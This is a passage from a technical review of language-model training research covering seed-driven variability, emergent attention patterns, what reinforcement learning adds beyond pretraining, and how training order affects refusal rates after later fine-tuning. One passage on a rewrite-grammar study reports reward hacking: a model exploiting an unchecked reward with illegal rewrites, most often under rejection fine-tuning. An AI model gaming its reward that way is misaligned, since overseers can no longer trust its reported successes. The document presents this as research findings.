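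Qin and colleagues trained 50 models with different seeds on each mixture of data, and all of them answered ordinary test questions perfectly. None of the 50 models trained without centre-embedded statements learned the structure rule, while those trained only on centre-embedded statements strongly favoured it. Models trained on 99% right-branching and 1% centre-embedded statements reliably learned the word-order rule.

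With more evenly mixed data, the seed mattered more. Some runs settled on one rule and scored close to 0% or 100% on the separating sentences. In others, scores on those sentences swung throughout training while ordinary accuracy stayed perfect. Qin and colleagues measured these swings by the average change in score between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. In every mixture, the runs with stable scores were those that had settled on one rule.

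Variety also affected commitment. When all the copied statements were centre-embedded but had fewer than five different sentence structures, the models memorised those structures, so they used the right rule on similar sentences but guessed on unfamiliar ones. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable. With at least 50, the models reliably learned the structure rule. Chance therefore had less effect on runs when the data was very uniform or very varied, though only varied data taught the models a general rule.

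Zhao and colleagues repeated the question task with 80 seeds and twice as many training steps. When they raised the centre-embedded share of the statements to 10%, the average score rose from near 0% to about 80%. But individual runs scored either 0% or between 80% and 100%. Even when every statement was centre-embedded, a few runs ended up using the word-order rule.

The experiments also varied the number of layers while keeping the centre-embedded share at 90%. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, which suggests that they applied neither rule consistently. Six-layer models followed a rule more consistently but differed more between runs, with most scoring 100% and some 0%. In this task, greater capacity made the choice of strategy depend more on the seed, which is path dependence in the narrow sense.

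### Learning where to look

Chance could have such a large effect if an ability depends on the model learning one particular thing, which it may or may not do in a given run. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found evidence of this in Pythia, a family of open language models. They examined five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each.

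In one test, a model saw a string of numbers, then the same string with its last number missing. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned to supply the missing number, but some runs of smaller models never did. The successful runs learned to do this at widely different points in training, and larger models learned earlier on average. In one 410-million-parameter run, the probability of the correct number stayed near zero for most of training, then rose to about 0.6 within 1,000 steps, less than 1% of the run.

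To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues looked at the model's attention heads, each of which has its own pattern of attention to earlier tokens. They took the checkpoint from just before the jump and replaced one head's pattern with its pattern from just after. They repeated this for every head to find the 16 whose replacement made the most difference. One of these had learned to attend to the preceding token, and another to the token that the model needed to copy. Together, such heads let a model find where the current number appeared before and repeat what came next.

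Copying the new patterns into the old checkpoint recovered most of the missing performance. The old checkpoint could apparently do most of the remaining calculation, and mainly lacked the ability to focus on the right parts of the input. The team found similar jumps in three other abilities: completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and identifying which of two people in a sentence received something.

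They then built an artificial task to study why attention patterns are hard to find. The input was 16 binary digits. Each output digit depended on whether the sum of three particular input digits was odd or even, and the model had to find the right three among 560 possible sets. The loss stayed flat for long periods and fell suddenly whenever the model found the right set for another output digit. Runs with different seeds found these sets in different orders and at different times.

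When each output depended on eight digits, there were 12,870 possible sets of digits, and a model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. With an added bias that directed attention to the right digits, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps.

Models with more heads did better on this task. Baherwani's post about the research, *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), compares heads to lottery tickets. If each head had a 5% chance of finding the right pattern, and one success were enough, a model with 8 heads would succeed 34% of the time and a model with 32 heads 81% of the time. Zhao and colleagues describe the same situation, in which each run either succeeds or fails and larger models have better odds. The calculation is only a rough guide, because heads do not learn independently and the Pythia abilities relied on several heads at once.

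The transplants show what the earlier checkpoint was missing, but not why one seed found the patterns sooner than another. The tests were simple, and each used a single example. When the researchers tried several examples of the copying task, the same model learned them at different times, though it used many of the same heads. The explanation might not carry over to larger models, since all the models tested had fewer than a billion parameters, or to abilities that involve more than finding the right token.

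### Most scores are stable

Chance has much less effect on broad measures of performance. *PolyPythias* (2025), by van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, covers 50 Pythia models, 45 of them newly trained, with ten seeds at each of the five sizes that Baherwani and colleagues later studied. The seeds changed the starting weights and how the training text was ordered and grouped. At each size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally similar across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs ended with unusual accuracy for their size, and both were 410-million-parameter models whose loss had spiked during training.

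The team also trained simple classifiers to read linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from the models' internal activity. The classifiers worked about equally well across seeds, so the models' representations contain similar information, though they may arrange it differently.

Individual answers varied more. The researchers measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Kappa settled at about 0.5. On questions with four equally common answers, this would mean that two models chose the same answer about 62% of the time. Kappa had been higher early in training, at about 0.7, probably because the models were all making the same mistakes.

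Training runs can have similar average scores but differ greatly in particular abilities. If a test drew equally on 100 independent skills, and each run had an even chance of gaining each one, most runs would gain between 40 and 60 of them, with a standard deviation of 5. Yet any two runs would differ on about half of the skills. Real skills are not this independent, but the example shows how van der Wal and colleagues could find stable scores in the same kind of model where Baherwani and colleagues found unpredictable abilities.

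Larger models show a similar contrast between stable average scores and more variable scores on a single test. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter models with three seeds. Their average scores were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, but their scores on a grammar test differed by up to 1.6 points. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), models trained on randomly selected text had a standard deviation across three seeds of around half a point at 1.3 billion parameters and under 0.1 points at 3.3 billion. Three seeds are enough to show that large swings in the average are uncommon, but could easily miss a failure that affects one run in ten.

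Fine-tuning can be less stable, even in a much larger model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. Accuracy varied more between seeds than with any change to the data or recipe that the study tested. The models from all three seeds reasoned entirely in Greek and at similar length, but the share of responses missing the required answer line ranged from 3% to 41%.

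### When does chance decide the outcome?

When runs with different seeds end up with different abilities, they may have diverged late in training, because they often receive their data in different orders until the end. On the original version of the question task, every run that Qin and colleagues trained was using the word-order rule when its training loss levelled off. The runs diverged only after that, as some moved toward the structure rule and others swung between the two.

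In the two unusual PolyPythias runs, statistics of the weights, such as their average size and spread, looked abnormal long before accuracy fell. But van der Wal and colleagues could not reliably predict final performance from these statistics until about 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps had passed.

Branching a run, as Kwok and colleagues did, would give a more direct answer. Researchers could save a model at several points in training, continue from each with many different data orders, and count how many branches gain the ability. If half the branches from the starting weights gain it but nearly all those from a later checkpoint do, gaining the ability became nearly certain somewhere between those two points, at least under ordinary training.

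Researchers can test whether early events matter, which concerns path dependence in the broad sense, by deliberately changing the start of training. Baherwani and colleagues briefly trained some 160-million-parameter models on artificial data, either nested brackets or grids of cells that change by fixed rules, before training them on ordinary text. In all four seeds, these models learned to repeat earlier words sooner than models that began with text, but they were not consistently better at continuing numbered lists. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) repeated a similar experiment three times with 154-million-parameter models and found that the same first stage sometimes sped up later learning and sometimes slowed it down, so an early change can matter even when its effect is unpredictable.

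A run that lacks an ability at the end of training might have gained it with more time. Smaller Pythia models tended to learn later, so some apparent failures may have been runs that stopped too soon. In these tests, Pythia models kept an ability once they had it, whereas some question-forming models repeatedly gained and lost the structure rule. Language models trained with different seeds can also diverge early in pretraining and then become more alike, as a later section explains.

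## Can reinforcement learning find strategies the earlier model lacked?

RL can reinforce only what a model has already tried, so researchers disagree about what it adds to a language model. Some think that pretraining and SFT supply the strategies, and RL makes the successful ones more common. If they are right, a strategy missing at the start of RL will stay missing, however long RL continues. Others think RL can also build strategies that the earlier model did not have in any usable form.

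Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, coding and puzzles, where a program can check the final answer. The model typically earns a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the steps in between.

### Solving a problem once in many attempts

A higher score after RL fits both views, because it could come from using an old strategy more often or from learning a new one. To separate them, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

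1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Suppose a base model (the model before RL) solves each of ten problems on 10% of attempts. After RL, it solves seven of them on 90% of attempts and never solves the other three. Its average success rate on a single attempt, called pass@1, has risen from 10% to 63%. With 12 attempts at each problem, however, the base model solves about 72% of the problems on average, and the RL model solves only 70%. With more attempts, the base model approaches 100% while the RL model stays at 70%.

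Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, coding and problems with images. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the RL-trained model could. In one run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

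With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model had 25 such problems and had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of them. The pattern was the same in coding, where lucky guesses are very unlikely because a program has to pass every test.

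They also used perplexity to measure how likely the base model was to produce the RL model's solutions. Perplexity is lower when a model gives each successive token a higher probability. The RL model's solutions had the low perplexity typical of the base model's most likely outputs. The perplexity evidence is limited because it covers only two problems.

Fine-tuning a model on worked solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, raised pass@k well above the base model's level throughout the tested range. The limit therefore seems to come from RL on the model's own attempts rather than from post-training in general. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. The RL model's less varied output explains part of its loss at large *k*, but making its sampling as random as the base model's did not close the gap.

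### When is a strategy missing?

Pass@k cannot prove that a model lacks a solution because, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even sampling tokens at random would eventually produce a correct proof. Saying that a model lacked a strategy can therefore only mean that the strategy was too rare to appear in a realistic number of attempts.

A rise in pass@k does not prove that RL created a new strategy. If RL raises the probability of a solution from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500, the chance of seeing it within 1,024 attempts goes from about 10% to 87%. The problem will look newly solvable even though the earlier model could already produce the solution.

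Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that results like Yue and colleagues' hold only on tasks where the base model already has a decent pass@k. Such tasks leave few unsolved problems on which RL could show a gain.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found support for both sides. They trained two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B, with RL on mathematics. Most often, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues had reported. But on BoxNet, a puzzle that the Qwen model rarely solved at first, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On a set of programming contest problems, pass@1024 moved in opposite directions depending on whether the RL training covered only mathematics or included some coding.

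The same team compared the Qwen model's solution routes before and after RL. An exhaustive search and an algebraic shortcut, for example, counted as different routes. For each of 240 questions, they sampled 16 responses from each version of the model. The average number of routes per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL, but 12.7% of the RL model's responses took a route that appeared in none of the base model's responses to that question. In one programming question, all 16 base responses compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 RL responses used binary search.

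However, sixteen responses from the base model are too few to show that a strategy is new. A strategy that the model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in any of them. Cheng and colleagues also show mathematically that changing the frequencies of existing strategies can by itself raise or lower pass@k, so RL could have produced their results without creating new strategies.

RL may also change how a model writes out its reasoning while its internal representations change little. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied addition in checkpoints of Olmo 3. Simple classifiers could read the carried digits from the model's internal activity about equally well after SFT and after RL. But when Dalton gave each checkpoint's written reasoning to the others, the reasoning from the RL checkpoint led to more correct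 answers, whichever checkpoint finished the problem. Altering the carry information mostly failed to control the answer, so the classifiers may have found information that the model does not use.

### How pretraining shapes the winning style

If RL mainly selects, the earlier training determines what it can select from. This is hard to study in most published models because their developers do not disclose the training data. For *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) therefore pretrained their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. The data combined mathematical documents with up to three collections of solved problems, each in a recognisable style. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 used two different styles of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 used prose. The researchers then trained the models on GSM8K with RL.

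A small model that had seen all three styles switched to the TinyGSM style for almost all its answers within the first pass through the RL questions, and most of its gain in accuracy came at the same time. By the end of training, its pass@64 had fallen slightly.

In most of the experiments with small models, RL settled on the answer style that was most accurate at the start, but there were exceptions. In one pair of models, pretraining repeated OpenMathInstruct1 four times for the first model and eight times for the second. Both began RL with a similar mixture of styles (62% OpenMathInstruct1 and 28% TinyGSM in the first model), and in both the TinyGSM answers were more accurate. The first model switched almost entirely to TinyGSM, but the second switched to OpenMathInstruct1, reached a lower accuracy than the first and then got worse.

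The feedback that favours common strategies, described in an earlier section, cannot explain the difference by itself, because the starting frequencies were similar. The extra repetitions must have changed something else that affected the outcome. This is not path dependence in the strictest sense, because the two models' training data differed overall. But the RL stage used the same questions and reward for both, and its result depended on their earlier training.

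Model size also changed the result. When the billion-parameter model trained on all three collections, RL moved it toward prose, even though prose was its rarest style at the start and the TinyGSM style was its most accurate. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues suggest that the larger model had more capacity to answer correctly in prose. A small model kept some of its prose answers when the penalty for moving away from the pretrained model was stronger. Its pass@1 was about the same as with the weaker penalty, and its pass@64 no longer fell.

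Some of the gain from RL must have come from carrying out a style better, as well as from choosing one. A small model pretrained only on TinyGSM had no other style to choose, yet it still improved. The billion-parameter model pretrained on all three collections also improved from 33.4% to 43.8% on MATH-500, a harder test that the RL stage had not used.

### Habits that help a model improve

The same RL recipe can greatly improve one model and barely improve another. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trace such differences to four habits: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backward from the goal.

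The number puzzle Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, illustrates all four. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5, 6 and 7 and the target is 24. A solver might try 5 × 6, fail to reach 24 from there and start again (backtracking). Since 24 is 3 × 8, the solver can then try to make 8 from 5, 6 and 7 (working backward, which gives a subgoal). 7 + 6 − 5 makes 8, and multiplying by 3 confirms the answer (checking).

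RL cannot strengthen habits that never appear, so Gandhi and colleagues took models that lacked them and first fine-tuned the models on a small number of examples of those habits. The models then made large gains under RL. This experiment is stronger evidence than comparing two existing models, which differ in many other ways, because it changes the habits and then repeats the RL.

The list of habits is incomplete, and different tasks may reward different ones, but it shows why a score taken before RL can be misleading. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) likewise notes that two pretrained models with similar accuracy may differ greatly in what post-training can build on. A later section covers measurements intended to forecast the gains from RL.

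### Learning when to use each strategy

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which strategies a model had before RL. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, and arithmetic problems in which numbers wrap around at 11. They replaced the numbers in each problem with randomly assigned symbols to limit how much the model could rely on arithmetic it already knew.

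The problems used arithmetic modulo 11 and came in two types. An evaluation problem gives a starting number and a list of operations, and asks for the result. For example, if the starting number is 7 and the operations are to add 3, add 10 and multiply by 4, the successive values are 10, 9 and 3. An inversion problem gives the operations and the result, and asks for the starting number. If adding 3 and then 1 to an unknown number gives 3, the number is 10.

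The researchers used SFT to teach two strategies: forward reasoning, which follows the operations in order, and backward reasoning, which starts at the end and undoes them. Either strategy can solve both evaluation and inversion problems, but each is awkward on one type. Forward reasoning on an inversion problem has to carry an unknown *x* through every operation and then solve an equation, and backward reasoning on an evaluation problem has to do the same with the unknown result.

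One group of models learned only forward reasoning, another only backward reasoning, and a third saw each strategy on a random half of the examples. On problems with two to five operations, all three groups scored about 80%. The single-strategy models were almost perfect on the type of problem that suited their strategy and scored between 55% and 65% on the other type. The mixed models could handle both types but picked a strategy at random, so they used the wrong one half the time.

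Krishnamurthy and colleagues then used RL to train the models on problems with six to nine operations. The table gives their results on these harder problems, including a comparison in which RL used only the easier ones.

| Strategies taught in SFT | Before RL | After RL on 2–5 operations | After RL on 6–9 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
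| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

The single-strategy models levelled off at about 50% and 60% during RL, while the mixed models reached at least 95%. Before RL, the forward-only models had the best score on these problems, so anyone choosing a starting model by its score would have picked one that RL could improve only a little.

The mixed models improved mainly because they learned, within about 40 training steps, to use forward reasoning for evaluation problems and backward reasoning for inversion problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this strategy selection. It is more flexible than the convergence in *Echo Chamber*, where models came to use one style for all questions. But it can look like convergence if most problems suit the same strategy. When 90% of the RL questions were evaluation problems, about 90% of the mixed models' answers used forward reasoning, because it suited that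 share of the problems.

Accuracy within each strategy also rose, but more slowly. The backward-only models went from 38.9% to 96% on the harder inversion problems, while their score on evaluation problems stayed at about 12%. Accuracy within a strategy rose only when RL used harder problems than SFT had. RL on the easier problems helped only the mixed models, which could still learn which strategy to select.

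No new strategy appeared in any of these experiments. A forward-only model never discovered backward reasoning, although it would have earned much more reward by doing so. Its score on the harder inversion problems was 10.7% before RL and 11.0% after.

Having both strategies did not guarantee success either. When the researchers raised the learning rate fivefold, the mixed models' reward ended between 51% and 54% in three of four settings and at 96% in the fourth. A model that used one strategy for everything would get about 50%. Fast training may have made the models in those three settings settle on one strategy before they learned to choose between the two, but the paper does not examine which strategies they used.

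### Building shortcuts from known steps

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, reached a different conclusion using a puzzle in which they could check every step. The puzzle is a rewrite grammar, a set of rules for replacing letters with strings of letters and back again. Three of its rules are

- *a* ↔ *qs*
- *q* ↔ *nd*
- *s* ↔ *iq*

Replacing a letter with its string is an expansion, and replacing a string with its letter is a contraction. Every string belongs to only one letter, so a contraction is never ambiguous. The researchers pretrained a small transformer from scratch on long random sequences of these single steps. In the RL stage, the model received a string and had to contract it to a target letter. To get from *ndiq* to *a*, for example, it could write

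*ndiq* → *qiq* → *qs* → *a*

The model could take a shorter route by contracting *nd* and *iq* at the same time, going straight from *ndiq* to *qs*. Abdulsalam and colleagues call this a parallel contraction. The model could also combine two successive steps and go straight from *qiq* to *a*, which they call a macro. Neither kind of shortcut appeared in pretraining.

The shortcuts mattered because the model had only 256 tokens for its answer and had to write out each step in full. Solving one contraction at a time fitted within this limit for the easiest group of problems, but each harder group needed one more contraction than the last, so this method ran out of tokens. RL training used the three easiest of the five groups, and the tests covered all five.

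Before RL, the model made 1,024 attempts at each of 16 problems in every group. It solved 62.5% of the easiest problems at least once, 18.75% of the second group, 6.25% of the third and none in the two hardest. The 32,768 failed attempts in those two groups suggest an average success rate below about 1 in 10,000. After RL, the model could solve problems in the hardest groups within 16 attempts. The earlier model may have been able to find these solutions too, but far too rarely to be useful.

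The new ability developed in stages. At first, RL made the model better at single contractions. Macros began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single contractions by about iteration 12,500. Parallel contractions spread later. By the end, the model had already used most of the macros in its answers at earlier checkpoints, so it did not depend on finding a new one by chance each time.

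The reward checked only that the steps followed on from one another and ended at the right letter, not that each step was legal. RL could therefore have taught the model to cheat by inventing rewrites that no rule allows, but it mostly did not. Rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate its own successful attempts, improved faster than RL at first but then levelled off, and many of its shortcuts were illegal.

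The RL method was GRPO, which scores each attempt against others on the same problem. Suppose that *n* of *G* attempts succeed, and that a certain rewrite appears in *k*⁺ of the successes and *k*⁻ of the failures. Leaving out some details of the algorithm, the rewrite becomes more common if

*k*⁺/*n* − *k*⁻/(*G* − *n*)

is positive and less common if it is negative. Now suppose that two of four attempts succeed, and that an illegal rewrite appears in one success and both failures. The result is 1/2 − 2/2 = −1/2, so GRPO discourages the rewrite. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures, finds the rewrite in half of the remaining examples and teaches the model to copy it.

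### Why the earlier steps had to come in chains

Abdulsalam and colleagues then varied the pretraining to find out what RL needed from it. The program that generated the training sequences picked one legal step at a time, and a weight *ρ* made contractions more likely. If three expansions and one contraction are possible, and all else is equal, the probability of choosing the contraction is

*ρ* / (3 + *ρ*)

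which is 25% when *ρ* is 1 and 57% when *ρ* is 4. After pretraining with a high *ρ*, shortcuts appeared earlier in RL and became more common. After pretraining with a low *ρ*, the model never used them reliably.

But raising *ρ* increases both the overall share of contractions the model sees and how often they occur in a row. To separate these effects, the researchers made a control dataset with about the same overall share of contractions as at *ρ* = 2 but fewer consecutive ones. The model trained on it behaved like the one trained at *ρ* = 1 and did not develop shortcuts the way the *ρ* = 2 model did, which suggests that the amount of practice alone does not explain the shortcuts.

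So the shortcuts depended on whether contractions had appeared in chains, not on how often they had appeared. This makes sense if a macro forms by merging steps that the model already tends to take in succession, because a model that has mostly seen isolated contractions would have fewer such runs to merge. The evidence is a single control in a small network, and it concerns the order of steps within training sequences, not the order of whole training stages. Still, it shows that two models can practise the same skill about equally often and differ in the shortcuts they can build from it during RL.

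### The same test on a larger model

Letters and strings are arbitrary, so the model might have memorised a list of rewarded rewrites. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the test using Boolean circuits on Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model with 4 billion parameters. The model had to simplify each circuit, which is a list of logical operations called gates. One gate, XOR, is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, so *B* XOR *B* is always false. An ordinary solution to *A* XOR (*B* XOR *B*) first replaces the bracket with "false" and then simplifies the result to *A*, while a macro does both in one step.

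The researchers gave the gates made-up names so that the model could not easily use simplifications it remembered from pretraining. SFT taught the model what the names meant and how to remove one gate at a time, but included no examples of the macros the researchers later studied. RL then rewarded correct final answers of at most 128 tokens.

After SFT, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fit within the limit but rarely solved longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After RL, with only 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits in four groups of 40, ordered from easiest to hardest. All of these solutions used at least one valid macro, and none depended on an invalid step.

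The macros worked with new variable names in each problem, so the model had not just memorised strings. It also correctly applied one macro that training had never required, reducing *X* OR (*Y* XOR *Y*) to *X* in 7 of the 9 circuits where it could. But it never reduced (*X* AND *Y*) OR *X* to *X*, despite 11 opportunities. The macros it had learned all remove a part that is always true or always false, and this expression has no such part. RL had extended what the model could do, but only to closely related cases.

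### Why the two studies differ

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new strategy. The shortcuts in the grammar combine steps that the model already knew, but they were more than a reshuffling of complete solutions, because the earlier model had produced none for the hardest problems. A forward-only model in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' study would have had to replace its whole way of working. Someone who counts only that kind of change as a new strategy could say that neither study found one.

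RL may also find shortcuts more easily than it finds a switch from forward to backward reasoning. Saving one step may be enough to bring a problem within the token limit, so the model can find shortcuts one at a time and earn rewards along the way. A partial switch to backward reasoning probably earns nothing extra. The arithmetic experiments also had no comparable pressure to shorten solutions.

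Other differences may matter just as much. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran RL for 500 to 1,000 steps, while macros in the grammar began to spread only after about 5,000. They also trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, and penalized movement away from the starting model with a coefficient 50 times as large. They accept that longer RL on harder problems might produce new strategies. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it is not clear which explains the difference in results. A useful test would be to train a forward-only model for much longer, with a token limit that forward reasoning could not meet.

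In both studies, earlier training shaped the result by determining which attempts the model would make. A forward-only model made no backward attempts for RL to reward. A model that had rarely seen consecutive contractions presumably produced few runs of them to compress. The three groups of arithmetic models show that such weaknesses don't always appear in the score before RL.

### Combining skills the model already has

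Many useful strategies combine simpler ones, so the dispute also depends on whether RL can teach a model to combine them. Yuan and colleagues taught a model to predict what various functions do to a string of text. They then used RL on problems that applied one function to the output of another, *g*(*f*(*x*)). The model learned to solve combinations it had not been trained on, including chains of more than two functions. The ability carried over to a different kind of task if the model had already learned that task's basic skills. Training on the same data by next-token prediction had none of these effects, and neither did RL on single functions, which improved performance only on those functions.

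A result from Krishnamurthy and colleagues seems to conflict with this. They used RL on problems that chained three to five arithmetic problems together. RL worked well if SFT had included some two-part chains, but without them it brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the separate parts.

The length of the first chains might explain the conflict. Suppose a model passes a result correctly from one part to the next 10% of the time and makes no other mistakes. It will solve a two-part problem in 10% of attempts, but a four-part problem, which has three links, in only 0.1%. In eight attempts, it has a 57% chance of solving the two-part problem at least once and a less than 1% chance of solving the four-part one. When all eight attempts fail, the model learns nothing from that problem under GRPO. Starting with short chains would produce some successes for RL to reinforce.

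*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports results that fit this explanation. On chains of four string functions, models trained with RL alone stayed below 3% accuracy. Models that first received supervised training on combined problems started RL at about 40% on one set of functions and 48% on another, and RL raised these scores to about 50% and 61%. These models used half as many training tokens as those trained with RL alone.

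Abdulsalam and colleagues also question Yuan and colleagues' result because Yuan's model had already gone through ordinary pretraining, where it may have learned general patterns for combining operations. RL might then have strengthened an existing ability to combine them. The rewrite grammar avoids this problem because the researchers knew everything in the model's pretraining data.

The structure of a solution also affects how readily models learn it through RL. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, classified Countdown solutions by structure. For example, (3 + 5) × (7 − 4) is balanced because it splits into two separate calculations of equal size, while 3 + (5 × (7 − 4)) is nested to the right, with the subtraction inside the multiplication and the multiplication inside the addition. After RL, models could solve puzzles with more numbers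 than in training and use structures they had not practised. They learned shallow, balanced structures first and stayed weak on those nested to the right.

Training on separate skills does not seem to teach models to combine them in more realistic tasks either. In *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics tests, RL on two separate skills often brought accuracy above 69% on each, but the models usually failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks was more useful and also improved the separate skills.

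Problems that need a different kind of method are harder still. In *OMEGA*, accuracy on these stayed near zero after RL in most settings. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reported more success with combinations in coding, where a model can often join existing pieces of a program without inventing a new line of reasoning. After a sudden jump in training performance at around step 200, its 4-billion-parameter model could combine skills it had practised separately. It still scored near zero on simulation problems that needed a new approach, such as finding paths that repeat exactly. The run may have been too short, since it lasted only 300 steps and shortcuts in the rewrite grammar took thousands of iterations to spread.

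## Does the order of training stages change the result?

As an earlier section explained, the most recent training stage usually has the most influence on a model, and this alone can make two orders of the same stages produce different models. Order has a further effect if the models still differ after both go through the same final stage, or if an early stage changes what a model learns from a later one. The experiments below deliberately vary the route, so they mostly concern path dependence in the broad sense.

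### Similar models that respond differently

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) studied the final window of pretraining, the last text a model sees before supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They started from a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, taken after about 49 billion tokens of pretraining. They trained six copies, each on 500 million more tokens of a different kind of text: ordinary web pages, web pages selected by another filter, writing about values and how AI models should behave, safety text, mathematical web pages, or synthetic educational text. The safety text contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts.

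All six copies then went through the same SFT, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. The last stage was DPO, with 60,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers that mainly rewarded helpfulness. These shared stages serve the same purpose as Mutlu's common final stage.

After SFT, the web-text copy refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety-text copy refused 88.2%. The two also scored within about a point of each other on instruction following and general ability. DPO then made both refuse less often, although it did not target refusal. The web-text copy's refusal rate fell 32.2 percentage points, to about 57%. The safety-text copy's rate fell 24.0 points, to about 64%, so it ended higher despite starting slightly lower.

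The filtered web pages and the mathematical text gave no such protection. The writing about values had mixed effects, even though it contained more explicit refusals than the safety text, so the safety text probably did not work by teaching stock refusal phrases. The results for the synthetic educational text are harder to interpret. It protected refusals well on one of the three tests and hardly at all on another, but after DPO the copy trained on it had an overall refusal rate not significantly different from that of the safety-text copy. The safety text protected refusals most consistently, but other kinds of text may also work.

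DPO changed the weights of the web-text and safety-text copies by almost exactly the same relative amount, so the safety-text copy was not simply harder to train. Lu and colleagues did not find the mechanism behind the protection. The protection also had drawbacks, as the safety-text copy refused more harmless requests and scored 0.9 points lower on general ability. When a separate classifier rated how harmful the two copies' outputs were, the difference was weak at most.

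### Reversing the last two windows

The six copies saw different text, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of order. To isolate it, Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on both the filtered web pages and the safety text, in opposite orders, and then applied the same SFT and DPO. Averaged over the three tests, refusal fell by about 21 points in the copy that saw the safety text last and by about 36 points in the copy that saw it first, roughly the same drop as if it had never seen that text.

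Order alone caused this effect, because the two copies trained on the same text. Recency explains part of it, since the later window had more influence, but SFT and DPO followed both windows. A simple recency effect should also be strongest right after the window and then fade. In the main experiment, the web-text and safety-text copies refused about equally often after SFT and began to differ only during DPO.

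The same pattern appeared when RL replaced DPO. Lu and colleagues used GRPO to train the web-text and safety-text copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both reached about 59% accuracy, but the refusal rate fell by 16.9 points in the web-text copy and 6.1 in the safety-text copy. On Countdown, the number puzzle from the previous section, both reached about 40% accuracy, and refusal fell by 18.2 points in the web-text copy and 10.5 in the safety-text copy.

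A second model family, Pythia-1B, gave a similar result under DPO, with losses of 25.3 and 10.5 points. Its two copies differed by almost five points before DPO, so this comparison is less controlled. Lu and colleagues repeated the SFT and later stages with three seeds, but they seem to have trained most of the final windows only once. The reported spread between seeds therefore leaves out chance differences from the window itself. Even so, the direction of the effect was the same in both model families and for every post-training method they tried.

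The effect faded when the window was small relative to earlier pretraining. For a checkpoint trained on 49 billion tokens, the window added about 1% more training, and the safety-text copy lost 9.1 points less than the web-text copy, though some test questions behind this figure overlapped with the safety text. When Lu and colleagues added the same window to a checkpoint trained on 504 billion tokens, the gap was 3.0 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5. At 4 trillion tokens, it was about 0.5 points. Shrinking the window at the 49-billion-token checkpoint also reduced the gap, which was clear with a window of 50 million tokens and almost absent with 5 million.

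For a model pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, a 1% window would be 40 billion tokens. Some mid-training stages are about that large, so they might have similar effects, but Lu and colleagues did not test a window of that size.

### Early goals in maze agents

In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the earlier of two windows had little lasting effect. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found much longer-lasting effects of early training in small RL agents. Each agent moved through simulated mazes containing one object. It received a reward for reaching the object and a small penalty for every other move. The objects came in three colours and four shapes, giving 12 combinations. Brown and Young trained one agent on each object, then trained copies of these agents on a second object, for a total of 12 single-stage and 96 two-stage agents.

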